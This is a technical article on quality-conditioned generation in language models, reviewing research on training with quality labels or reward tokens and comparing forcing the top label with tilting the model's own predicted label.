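# Quality-conditioned generation: fixing a language model's predicted quality score, and the trade-off with style matching

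## How a quality score is trained into a model and fixed at inference

Quality-conditioned generation steers a language model towards better text by giving it, before it writes, a label for how good the text should be. Developers start with training text that people, votes or another model have given a number or grade for quality. They write this score next to the text as a label, usually one of a few levels such as "low", "medium" and "high", and train the model on both together. At inference, when the trained model is in use, placing a label before the output makes the output resemble the training text that had the same label.

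A model trained this way can often write the quality label itself before it writes anything else. The user can keep this predicted label or replace it with the highest level, which is called forcing the top label. Forcing the top label is meant to produce a better answer, but it may also change other features of the text, because scores in real collections reflect more than the care that went into the writing. High-scoring text may come from different authors, deal with easier questions or use another register, and the model learns to associate all of these traits with the same label. A user may therefore have reason to start from the predicted label instead, or to get the style right first and address quality afterwards.

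### Background

Language models write by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(text) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that actually came next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Pretraining applies this training to a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set of prompts with answers worth imitating, and commonly counts only the answers in the loss. To generate text, a program draws one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

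A reward model is a model trained to score outputs, often from human preferences. Developers have two well-established ways of using such scores. Filtering means training only on the best-scored examples, which discards the rest of the text. Reranking means generating several outputs, scoring them and keeping the best, which multiplies the computation needed for each request. A quality label avoids both drawbacks in principle, because the poor text stays in the training data, marked as poor, and the user generates only one output.

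The idea comes from machine translation. English has one "you" where German has a familiar and a polite form, so a system translating into German has to guess. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, used rules to detect politeness in the German side of the training data, added a matching tag to the English side, and let the user choose the tag at test time. Kobus, Crego and Senellart (2016), in *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation*, extended this to subject matter, with tags for six domains such as medicine, news and tourism. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, applied it beyond translation by training a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text prefixed with "control codes" such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" and "Reviews". The code for reviews could also include a star rating. After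 "Rating: 5.0" the model generated praise for a hair product, and after "Rating: 1.0" a complaint about a flimsy case. These ratings resemble quality labels, except that they grade the product rather than the review, so a one-star review can be very well written.

### The method, step by step

The first step is to score the training text, and almost anything that returns a number can be the scorer. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used three: a classifier for toxic comments, a detector of personal information such as phone numbers, and a program that counts breaches of the Python style guide. Scores for general quality usually come from a model. For instance, the web collection FineWeb-Edu carries scores for educational value from a small regressor fitted to 410,000 pages that a large language model had graded from 0 to 5. The label reflects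 only what the scorer measures, so a score from a phone number detector doesn't indicate whether the surrounding sentence is good.

Next the developers sort the scores into levels, commonly by setting a fixed cut-off or by putting the same number of texts in each level. With a fixed cut-off, every text above some value gets the better label, however many there are. Korbak and colleagues used two labels, "good" and "bad", and for personal information and code style they set the cut-off at zero, so a single detected fault in a sentence or line made it "bad". Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, used ten levels of equal size so that no label would dominate the training data. The top label then marks the best tenth of whatever was collected, which may still be poor if the collection is poor, whereas the top label under a fixed cut-off marks text that met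 a set standard.

The number of levels in the score also matters. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the FineWeb-Edu score, placed in front of each document while pretraining a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Scores rounded to whole numbers made no noticeable difference to training. They had only three levels, because the collection had already dropped everything below 3. With scores kept to one decimal place, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark results of ordinary training on 100 billion. Those benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and the evaluation supplied an empty label, so the result concerns how fast a model learns and doesn't show how well a fine-grained label would steer its output.

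The developers then write the label before the text. The label may be a new token or an ordinary word in brackets, and it may cover a whole document or a small part of one. Korbak and colleagues labelled every sentence, or every line of code, and found that this worked substantially better than one label per document. Most recipes also leave some text unlabelled, so that the model still works without a label. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1 per cent of sentences unlabelled, and Fan and colleagues dropped the label 10 per cent of the time. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put web addresses instead of quality labels before documents and spent the last tenth of training on plain text. Without that last stage, their model did worse when the address was missing.

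The model is still trained by next-token prediction, now on text with the labels added. At inference, the user sets the label by typing it where it appeared during training. If every sentence has a label, the model could write "bad" after any full stop. To prevent this, Korbak and colleagues forced "good" at the start and then set the probability of both labels to zero for the rest of the output. For Python code, they blocked only "bad", let the model write "good" before each line, and removed the labels afterwards.

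At least part of the benefit depends on supplying the label at inference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments on artificial text generated from formal grammars, where the true source of every string is known. Models trained with labels before the text predicted test text much better when it was labeled too. When the test text had no labels, their loss was no lower than that of models trained without labels.

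### Predicting the label or only following it

Let x be the prompt, q the quality label and y the text that follows. A model that writes the label and then the text gives the pair the probability

p(q, y | x) = p(q | x) × p(y | x, q)

The first factor is the model's guess at the quality level, given the prompt. The second is how it writes once the level is fixed. If nobody sets a label, the chance of any particular text is a sum over all labels, each weighted by the guess:

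p(y | x) = Σ p(q | x) × p(y | x, q), summed over q

Castillo, Liu and colleagues use this sum in *Steerable by Design* (2026) to explain what setting a label does. Their example has two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary language model has to infer the source from the context, so a few Reddit-like sentences can make it write like Reddit. Supplying the source as an input removes the guess p(q | x) from the prediction and leaves only p(y | x, q). The model also infers quality from the context. A prompt full of spelling mistakes suggests that the surrounding text is careless, so a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue it carelessly. Fixing the quality label is meant to override that inference.

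Both factors appear in the training loss, as a sum:

loss = −log p(q | x) − log p(y | x, q)

Developers can keep the first term, which trains the model to predict the right label, or drop it by masking the label. A masked label stays in the sequence where the model can read it, but its tokens do not count in the loss. The model then learns p(y | x, q) but not p(q | x), so it will follow a label that someone else provides but has no trained prediction of the label to overwrite.

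Developers differ on whether to count the label in the training loss. Korbak and colleagues trained on label and text jointly. Gao and colleagues masked the web address, leaving it out of the loss, because preliminary runs that included it scored slightly worse on benchmarks. Their model still responded to addresses. On a test of common-sense questions, given without worked examples, it scored 54.7 per cent with no address, 60.9 per cent with a trivia site's address in front of the question, and 53.6 per cent with the address of the forum 4chan. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps quality labels in the loss during pretraining and masks them during supervised fine-tuning. The developers of the language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) put a line describing type, language, domain and source in front of each training text. They counted the line in the loss for about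 3.8 trillion tokens, then masked it, on the hypothesis that the model had by then learned to use it and that the rest of training should focus on the text. After the switch, training no longer corrected the model's predictions of the line.

Masking does no harm if the top label will always be forced, because p(q | x) would go unused anyway. But it makes starting from the predicted label impossible unless a second system does the predicting. Kobus and colleagues used a separate classifier to predict each sentence's domain tag. Castillo and colleagues built the predictor into the model. Their labels are descriptive features of the upcoming passage, which reach the model through a separate channel rather than as tokens in the text. An additional training objective teaches the model to predict these features, and at inference it uses its own predictions unless a user sets the features.

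Even when the loss includes the label, the model's prediction of it is informative only if the label follows relevant text, such as a prompt or the earlier sentences of a document in which each sentence has its own label. This is because the model reads from left to right and can base its prediction only on what comes before the label. If the label comes first in a document, the model's best guess is the overall frequency of each label in the training data. With ten equal-sized levels, that is one in ten for every level, whatever the user is about to ask. In one of CTRL's sample outputs, the label does follow relevant text: given the "Reviews" code and the words "A knife", the model finished a sentence praising the knife, wrote "Rating: 4.0" unasked, and went on to a second favourable review.

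### A label before the text and a label after it

The same pair of label and text can also come in the opposite order. By the chain rule of probability,

p(q, y | x) = p(y | x) × p(q | x, y)

and this is what a model learns when the label stands after the text. The total probability is the same as before, but the model now writes y without having seen any label and only then grades what it has written. A label before the text steers, and a label after it rates. Setting an after-label to "high" at inference accomplishes nothing, since the text is already there. What an after-label offers is a built-in scorer for reranking, and Tomani and colleagues trained one translation model of each kind to compare the two uses. In translation "before" means before the translation: their steering label, like the politeness tag, comes at the end of the source sentence.

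Fan and colleagues pretrained models with quality scores placed either before or after each document. They excluded the scores placed before the document from the training loss and included those placed after it, so in the second case the model also learned to grade the document. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 46.7 per cent over nine benchmarks. With scores before the document, accuracy was 47.3 per cent for finer scores and 46.6 for rounded ones. With scores after it, accuracy was 46.8 per cent for finer scores and 47.1 for rounded ones. One possible explanation is that a precise score gives the model more information when it is provided, while a rounded one is easier to learn to predict. However, the differences are small, and position and masking changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

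A steering model can also rate, by a detour. Bayes' rule turns the second factor around:

p(q | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, q) × p(q | x)

One can grade a finished text by multiplying its probability under each quality label by that label's prior probability, then picking the label with the highest result. This works even with masked labels if one supplies the prior probabilities by hand. It takes one pass over the text per label, so ten levels require ten passes. Keskar and colleagues used this method to find the type of source a sentence most resembled. They gave all sources equal prior probability because the true proportions favoured large sources too heavily. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top attribution from a forum for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations. A quality grade obtained this way could well be as sensitive to small edits.

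### What forcing the top label promises

Suppose a model has three quality labels to choose from for some prompt. The second column gives the probability that it predicts each label, and the third gives the chance that the answer is good given that label. The numbers are invented.

| Label | Probability that the model predicts it | Chance of a good answer under it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
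| medium | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| high | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

In ordinary sampling, the model draws its own label, and the chance of a good answer is the sum of the last column, 0.41. Forcing the top label replaces the second column with 0, 0 and 1. The chance of a good answer should then be 0.8, nearly double, without further training or extra outputs.

That promise assumes that overwriting the label works as well as having the model predict it. This is true by construction in one narrow case, when forced answers are compared with the model's own "high" answers to the same prompt. A language model computes the next token from the tokens before it, regardless of where they came from, so "high" has the same effect whether the model sampled it or the user typed it. If the model answered a prompt thousands of times, and 80 per cent of the answers that began with "high" were good, forcing "high"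 on that prompt would also produce good answers about 80 per cent of the time.

But figures like 0.8 usually come from many prompts pooled together, or from the training texts that earned the top label, so the prompts under "high" may differ from those under "low". Suppose the model predicts "low" for five of ten prompts, "medium" for three and "high" for two, with the same success rates as in the table, so the average is again 0.41. Forcing "high" on all ten may raise the average to 0.8 if the label governs how the answer gets written. If the label only reflected that two of the questions were easy, the other eight are as hard as before and the average stays at 0.41. The average could even fall if the training data has few examples that combine this kind of prompt with the top label, because the model then had little to learn from. Pooled figures alone cannot distinguish these cases, so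 someone has to overwrite the label and score the results.

In early translation experiments, Sennrich and colleagues overwrote the tags on 2,000 subtitles containing "you" so that every one was marked polite. Only 64 translations still came out informal. Some of these had strong cues in the source, such as "You foolish boy", which the model translated with the familiar pronoun under either tag. The BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human translation, was 17.9 with the forced polite tag, 20.7 with no tag, and 23.9 when each sentence got the tag that matched the human translation. The drop under the forced tag overstates the loss in quality, because part of it arose only because the human translator had chosen the other pronoun.

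Kobus and colleagues found larger penalties. Their texts on information technology lost between 10 and 14 BLEU points under any wrong domain tag. News translated under the parliamentary tag lost less than one point, presumably because the two kinds of prose are similar. Tags from the separate classifier, which was right for 83 to 98 per cent of sentences depending on the domain, scored within 0.3 points of the true tags in every domain. In both experiments, a tag that didn't fit the input lowered the score, sometimes by a lot. But quality has a best level, unlike politeness or subject matter. Using "high" on a prompt for which the model would have predicted "low" might harm the output as much as the tourism tag harms the translation of a software manual, or it might simply produce a better answer.

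## The case for always asking for the highest score

Developers who always force the top label hope to avoid the waste of filtering and the extra computation of reranking. They also avoid reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Reinforcement learning is more complex than ordinary training and can be unstable, whereas a quality label needs only next-token prediction. If the label captures the difference between good and bad writing, there is no reason to request a lower one.

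The argument for keeping bad examples is that the model can still learn from them. A rude forum post is still mostly grammatical English and may well be factually correct. Its tokens count in the loss, −log p(y | x, q), just as a polite post's do, and both posts update the same weights, so the model learns what they have in common from both. The label q only has to capture how they differ. Korbak and colleagues suggest that this separates what a model learns from what it writes. The model learns to predict bad sentences during training, but the label given at inference keeps it from producing them.

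Korbak and colleagues add a safety argument. Under the top label, a model imitates the best-scored part of its training text rather than searching for the output with the highest possible score, so it should be less prone to exploiting the scorer's mistakes. They compare this to quantilization, a proposal for safer decision-making in which an agent picks at random from, say, the top tenth of its options instead of taking the best one. An option with an absurdly high score is often one that the scorer has misjudged, and a random pick will rarely land on it.

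Most of the early evidence comes from three systems published in 2022 and 2023, and nearly all of it comes from models that are tiny by today's standards.

### Learning from bad text without imitating it

Korbak and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. Their three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information and avoiding breaches of Python style, each with its own scorer. For each task they compared ordinary pretraining with five methods that use the scores. Three of these were the "good" and "bad" labels, filtering, and unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of badly scored text. The other two weighted each sentence or line of code in the loss according to its score.

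When the label was fixed to "good", the generated text had an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. These scores are probabilities from the same classifier that supplied the labels, so they show that the model learned what the classifier measures, including any errors it makes. Training with labels hardly reduced general ability. In the toxicity and personal information tasks, the labelled models were slightly better than ordinary ones at guessing the last word of a passage, and about as good on language understanding tests after fine-tuning.

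Filtering was the strongest rival to labels. Korbak and colleagues kept the best-scoring quarter of the documents and trained on them four times, to match the number of tokens the other models were trained on. Filtering came first or second on every task and beat the labels on code style. To estimate lost ability, they measured how far each model's output probabilities had moved from those of a much larger model. By that measure, filtering did the most damage of any method on personal information and on code. But on HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work, only filtering matched ordinary pretraining when the models had 100 attempts per problem. So in the code task, keeping the bad examples and labelling them did not make the model better at programming than discarding them did.

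Some of the advantage of the labels may also come from being applied to smaller pieces of text, because Korbak and colleagues filtered whole documents but labelled single sentences or lines. A sentence label can mark the one insult in a long, useful article, while a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article.

Labels allow a stricter standard than a filter could. In the toxicity task, a sentence was labelled "good" only if the classifier gave it a probability of about 0.00056 or less of being toxic. In an online discussion of the work, Korbak and colleagues said they tended to set cut-offs this cautiously, marking only about the safest 5 per cent of sentences "good". The 95 per cent marked "bad" therefore included a great deal of harmless prose. If the safest sentences were of average length, an equally strict filter would have left about 166 million tokens, and the model would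 have had to train on them twenty times.

Korbak and colleagues also tested adding the labels only later in training. They took ordinary models that had seen half or nine-tenths of the data and fine-tuned them with labels on the rest. The model with labels throughout produced 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 at best when the labels came in halfway and 0.0023 at best when they came in for the last tenth. The gap was wider when another language model wrote prompts meant to draw out personal information and improved them over ten rounds. The model with labels throughout took all ten rounds to leak as much as the fine-tuned one did after one. It wasn't safe, though, because its leakage scores were still rising when the test ended.

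Their explanation is that learning good behaviour from the start is easier than forgetting bad behaviour later, though they call this a hypothesis and say they lack strong evidence for it. They compared the labels only with supervised fine-tuning. They also tried reinforcement learning, but left it out because their results with it were not competitive. They expected labelled pretraining to need more data than reinforcement learning from human feedback to produce a usable assistant, and recommended using it to reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed.

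### Fine-tuning on the model's own scored output

Labels can also go on text that the model itself has written. Lu, Welleck and colleagues, in *Quark*, a method presented in 2022, fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on its own output in a loop:

1. The model continues a large set of prompts. A scorer grades each continuation and adds it to a pool.
2. The program sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into equal levels, usually five. Each level has its own reward token, which serves as the quality label.
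3. The model trains on examples from all levels, with the matching reward token in front of each prompt.
4. The model continues the prompts again, this time with the top reward token in front, and the new continuations join the pool.

The program then sorts the pool again and the loop repeats. Because the levels are relative, the meaning of the top token keeps changing. A continuation that reached the top fifth in an early round may drop to the middle once better ones arrive. After training, the user always supplies the top token.

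For a continuation y of prompt x at level k, with reward token rₖ, training maximises

log p(y | x, rₖ) − β × Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p), summed over the tokens of y

The first term is ordinary next-token prediction with a label. The second is a penalty for diverging from the original model p₀. At every token, it measures the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of the model in training. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The constant β, normally 0.05, sets the weight of the penalty. When Lu and colleagues raised β, the text became more fluent and slightly more toxic.

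The main rival was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. PPO raises the probability of outputs that score better than expected, so it needs an estimate of what to expect. That estimate usually comes from an additional model, which can double the number of parameters in training. Quark needs no such estimate, because sorting the pool already shows which outputs are better than others. Lu and colleagues report that it trained faster than their own version of PPO and gave better results:

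| Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| The same, on story prompts from outside the training set | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts, after training towards positive | 0.0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
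| Positive continuations of positive prompts, after training towards negative | 99.1% | 32.2% | 27.5% |

Quark's text was also a little more fluent than PPO's, but its lead over PPO is small, and Lu and colleagues give no error bars. The scorer that supplied the rewards also graded the results, so human comparisons matter. On the ordinary toxicity prompts, raters found Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12 per cent of comparisons and more toxic in 12 per cent. On the story prompts, they found it less toxic in 15 per cent and more toxic in 8 per cent. They also favoured Quark on fluency in both sets. The safest conclusion is that Quark's label-based method matched PPO on toxicity with simpler training.

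For repetition, the third behaviour they tried to remove, Lu and colleagues compared Quark with unlikelihood training instead of PPO. Unlikelihood training in this case lowers the probability of repeating words. In text from a smaller GPT-2, 69 per cent of word pairs were repeats. Quark reduced this to 40 per cent, unlikelihood training to 24, and the two together to 19. Human raters also liked the combination best. Quark's weaker result than unlikelihood training is unsurprising, because unlikelihood training acts directly on each repeated token, while Quark learns only from one score for the whole text.

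To test whether the bad examples were needed, Lu and colleagues also trained only on the top level of the pool, which amounts to filtering, using a separate set of toxicity prompts. This cut toxicity further, from 0.194 to 0.115, but the text became much worse. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to a small set of top-scoring texts. As the argument for the top label requires, the lower levels had kept the model's language varied and fluent while the top token steered it away from toxicity.

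In the other test, all new continuations came from the original GPT-2 instead of the model in training. Toxicity was 0.291 instead of 0.194, and the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 18 per cent instead of under 4. That version is close to putting labels on a fixed collection of text, so a large part of Quark's success comes from repeatedly sampling at the top label. The repetition also weakens the comparison with quantilization. A model that repeatedly imitates the top fifth of a pool and refills the pool with the results moves towards higher scores, much as it would under reinforcement learning, and the drift penalty becomes the main restraint.

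### One translation instead of 1,024

The reduction in inference compute is easiest to see in translation, where reranking was already common. Tomani and colleagues trained a 551-million-parameter model on 295.8 million English–German sentence pairs. A separate 2-billion-parameter model produced the scores used to assign the ten quality labels.

Tomani and colleagues first forced each level in turn, and the quality of the translations rose with the label. Given "Needless to say, it was chaos", the model wrote the German for "It was a very nice day" under the lowest label. Under a middle label it translated the chaos but left out "needless to say", and under the top label it translated the whole sentence almost perfectly. In another example, the lowest label produced a sentence about vaccine doses in Turkey, though the English mentioned only "the country". The training pairs with low labels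 evidently included many in which the German didn't match the English. The top label therefore stands for translating everything and adding nothing, which the model can attempt with any sentence.

Expert annotators then marked the errors in the translations. The error score, roughly the number of errors per translation, was 1.43 for the labelled model with the top label forced and 1.81 for the same model trained without labels. Reranking, in which the large scorer picked one of 1,024 candidates from the unlabelled model for each sentence, gave 1.50. Both improvements over 1.81 are statistically significant, but Tomani and colleagues report no test of 1.43 against 1.50, so the results suggest only that one labelled translation was about as good as the best of 1,024 unlabelled ones.

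Labelling moves the scoring from translation time to training. The scorer has to grade 295.8 million pairs once, and reranking 1,024 candidates per sentence would require the same number of gradings after about 289,000 sentences. A busy translation service would pass that number quickly, and from then on the labelled model would take less computation overall, even without counting the work of generating the candidates.

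Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a stronger way of choosing among candidates, did catch up. It generates many translations and keeps the one most similar to the rest. With 50 candidates and no labels it scored 1.41, but a neural network had to make 2,450 comparisons per sentence. Forcing the top label on all 50 candidates improved the score to 1.36, so a user with enough compute can combine labels and reranking.

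The self-rating variant, with the label after the translation, generated 1,024 candidates and kept the one it had graded best. Its error score was 2.07, worse than the 1.81 of the model without labels, probably because its grades were unreliable. On single sentences, they had a correlation of 0.41 with human judgements, against 0.63 for the large scorer. Choosing the best of 1,024 candidates using unreliable grades tends to pick out translations that were graded too highly. The variant did better as a first filter, with an error score of 1.45 when its 50 best candidates were passed on to minimum Bayes risk decoding. Using labels in both positions was worse than using either alone.

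These comparisons all used the full, unfiltered training data. Tomani and colleagues also trained models on only the better-scored pairs, and graded the translations with COMET, an automatic metric on which higher is better:

| Training | English–German | English–Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| All data, no labels | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Filtered data, no labels | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| All data, top label forced | 87.1 | 87.8 |
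| Filtered data, top label forced | 87.3 | 87.7 |

For German, discarding the worse half of the data helped almost as much as labelling all of it. Filtering raised the score by 1.2 points and labelling raised it by 1.3. Adding labels to the filtered data gained a further 0.3 points, which is statistically significant but small. A developer who has already graded the data could get most of the benefit without labels by deleting the worse half.

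Labelling did much better in the Japanese results. It gained 2.1 points, while filtering gained only 0.5, and adding labels to the filtered data gained another 1.5. One possible reason is that the Japanese collection had only 33.9 million pairs, so discarding some of them did more harm. The filter was also different, using a fixed cut-off instead of keeping the top half. With only two language pairs, each filtered differently, we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

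COMET scores warrant some caution. The self-rating variant scored 86.5, above the 85.8 of the model without labels, although human annotators found more errors in the variant's translations. Tomani and colleagues did not have humans evaluate the models trained on filtered data, so the 0.3 points for German may not correspond to better translations.

They also tried forcing the top label with a large language model, Google's PaLM-2 Bison. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the English–German data, the version with labels scored 79.2 on the BLEURT metric, compared with 77.9 for the version without them. This suggests that a large pretrained model can learn to use the labels quickly. However, the scorer behind the labels belongs to a family of metrics developed from BLEURT, so the model may partly have learned to score well on such metrics rather than to translate better. The test also had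 no filtered version for comparison.

The choice of ten levels has less support than the main results. Tomani and colleagues tried 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 levels, and quality generally improved with more of them, mostly between 2 and 5. But they tested this on the self-rating variant, where a finer scale helps the model tell candidates apart rather than steer a translation. Quark offers more direct evidence, since more levels made the text generated under the top token less toxic, though the language was slightly worse. With more levels, the top one covers a smaller set of better text, so forcing it steers the model towards higher quality but leaves it fewer examples to learn from.

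### Later results on the same designs

Developers have since used reward tokens with newer models and harder tasks. In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models to use software tools over several turns of a conversation. A common recipe is supervised fine-tuning on successful examples, followed by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. The fine-tuning makes this more likely, because the model then tends to do the same thing each time.

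Zhong and colleagues instead fine-tuned on successes and failures together, with a high or low reward token before each of the model's turns. During reinforcement learning they drew a token at random for each attempt, so that a group would contain both good and bad ones, and at inference they forced the high token. They report these success rates:

| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
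|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | Ordinary | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Successes only | With reward tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Successes and failures, labelled | Ordinary | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Successes and failures, labelled | With reward tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Most of the gain came from the labelled failures in fine-tuning. This is the best later support for the idea that models can learn from bad examples. But none of the versions used the same failures without labels, so the effect of the labels can't be separated from the effect of the extra data. The percentages correspond to a test of 80 tasks, so with reward tokens during reinforcement learning, Qwen solved nine more tasks and LLaMA solved two more. The second difference could easily be chance. Without labelled fine-tuning, the tokens didn't help, presumably because the models had never learned what they meant.

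When Lu and colleagues drew Quark's reward token at random during sampling, instead of always using the top one, toxicity rose from 0.194 to 0.286. This result does not necessarily rule out random tokens for GRPO, because the two methods use their samples differently. Quark trains the model to imitate the best samples in its pool, so it needs as many good ones as possible. GRPO trains the model on the contrast between samples, so it needs some bad ones too. With both methods the user forces the top token after training, but asking for the highest score at every stage of training is not always the right policy.

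Labelled pretraining has grown as well. Cui and colleagues, including Quark's first author, used five quality labels in both pretraining and fine-tuning, on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues, who cite the "good" and "bad" labels as a forerunner, found that putting a well-chosen web address before the prompt can make harmful output less likely.

It is less clear that quality labels help a model learn more from the same text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of label during pretraining and found that web addresses sped up learning, while quality scores had no noticeable effect. Fan and colleagues found that coarse and fine scores differ in their effect, which may explain this result. In their later experiments, combining fine scores with web addresses brought no further gain, which suggests that the two supply some of the same information. Korbak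 and colleagues used only two labels, the coarsest possible division. Those labels helped steer the output, but the later results give little reason to expect that they also helped the model learn more from the bad text.

Pretraining with labels can also make a model's results worse when the user's prompt has no label. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* reports that, in experiments on artificial grammars, labelled pretraining improved results on tasks with long prompts and worsened them on tasks with short ones. The model can infer the missing label from a long prompt, but a short one contains too few clues. If a user always supplies the top label, the model doesn't have to infer it, so the harm affects people who use the same model without a label.

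## The case for starting from the score the model predicts

A model that has learned to write its own quality label estimates how likely each label is for a given prompt. If it gives "high" a probability of 20 per cent after one question and 1 per cent after another, high-scoring text followed prompts like the first far more often in training. Forcing the top label discards this estimate. The alternative is to use the predicted label as a guide to the quality attainable for that prompt, and to raise it only as far as it stays plausible.

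Few developers defend starting from the predicted score as a general rule about writing. The idea follows from how certain methods choose a label. The most developed of these methods come from game playing, where the score is a number of points and a program can play the game to check whether asking for a given score worked.

### Asking for a number of points

In offline reinforcement learning, a model learns to act from a fixed collection of recorded play, without trying anything out itself. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treated this as a problem of predicting sequences. They wrote each recorded game as

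R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where s is the state of the game, a is the action the player took, and R is the return, meaning the total reward still to come. The recordings contain whole games, so R is known at every step. The model learns to predict each action from everything before it, and so learns how players moved when they went on to collect 50 points and how they moved when they collected 5. At test time the user types in a target return, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target is 50 and the first move earns 3 points, the model next reads 47.

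The return works like a quality label, except that it changes during the game. On every task Chen and colleagues tried, the returns the model achieved were highly correlated with the returns they requested. In Pong and two simulated walking tasks, the two matched almost perfectly. In the submarine game Seaquest, the model could also respond to targets above the best score in its training data.

They also compared the method with filtering. On simulated robot tasks with plenty of data, imitating only the best tenth of the recordings did about as well. On Atari games with 1 per cent of the usual data, filtering did much worse. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, the labelled model averaged 267.5 in Breakout, against 28.5 for imitating the best tenth and 138.9 for imitating everything, although the labelled model's three runs varied widely. In the translation experiments of Tomani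 and colleagues, labels likewise had a clear advantage over filtering only for the language pair with less data.

The basic model learns to predict actions but not returns, so the user has to know which return to request. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had the model predict the return as well. The agent walked through three rooms and earned a reward at the door in the last one, but only if it had picked up a key in the first. The predicted chance of success changed when the agent picked up the key and when it reached the door. An agent that leaves the first room without the key can't succeed, whatever return the user requests, and a model that predicts the return can predict this failure.

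### Tilting the prediction towards higher scores

Choosing a target by hand is harder when one model plays many games. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a 200-million-parameter model on 41 Atari games. A target of 100 suits Boxing, where one of the four agents they compared scored exactly 100, but none of the four scored above 32 in Freeway. In *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, team members Xu and Lee (2022) asked how anyone could know whether a return is "both optimal and stably achievable" in a given game.

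Their answer was to let the model estimate it. Lee and colleagues moved the return to a position after the picture of the screen and before the action, and counted it in the loss. The model could then look at the game and give a probability to each possible return from −20 to 100. Sampling from these probabilities would only reproduce the mixed standard of the recordings, which came from agents at every stage from beginner to expert. So they tilted the probabilities towards high returns:

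log P(R | expert, …) = log P(R | …) + κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) + constant

The first term on the right is the model's own prediction, and the dots stand for the game so far. The second term grows with the return, from 0 at R_low = −20 to κ at R_high = 100. The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule with an assumed classifier, in which the probability that play is "expert" rises exponentially with the return at a rate set by κ. Lee and colleagues used κ = 10, so each extra point of return multiplies the odds by about 1.09, and the full range from −20 to 100 multiplies them by about 22,000. A return to which the model gives almost no probability is still very unlikely.

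The program then draws one return from the tilted distribution, and the model generates an action conditioned on that return. This repeats at every step, so the target falls after a bad mistake and rises when a good opportunity appears. A text model could do the same only if its training text had a label before each sentence or paragraph.

The resulting agent reached 126 per cent of human performance, averaged over the middle half of its scores across the 41 games, compared with 101 per cent for the recordings it learned from. In 31 of the games, it beat an otherwise identical model that imitated the recordings without using returns. It scored 14,706 against that model's 5,163 in Asterix, but only 5 against 63 in Bank Heist. These figures come from a single training run, but four extra runs of a smaller version varied little, so the overall gain is unlikely to be luck.

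Keeping the poor recordings also helped. When Lee and colleagues trained a smaller model on only the best tenth of the recorded games, plain imitation improved but the version with returns got worse. The version with returns, trained on all the data, beat plain imitation trained on the best tenth.

Both comparisons were with imitation, so they don't show how tilting compares with demanding the highest return in every game. We would need that comparison to separate this position from the case for always forcing the top label.

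The same calculation works for quality labels. In the earlier invented example, the model predicted "low", "medium" and "high" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the user weights them by 1, 2 and 4:

| Label | Predicted probability | Weight | Product | Probability after tilting | Chance of a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.2 |
| medium | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
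| high | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.8 |

Dividing each product by their total, 1.9, gives the tilted probabilities. The chance of a good answer is then about 0.55, compared with 0.41 if the model draws its own label and 0.8 if the user forces "high".

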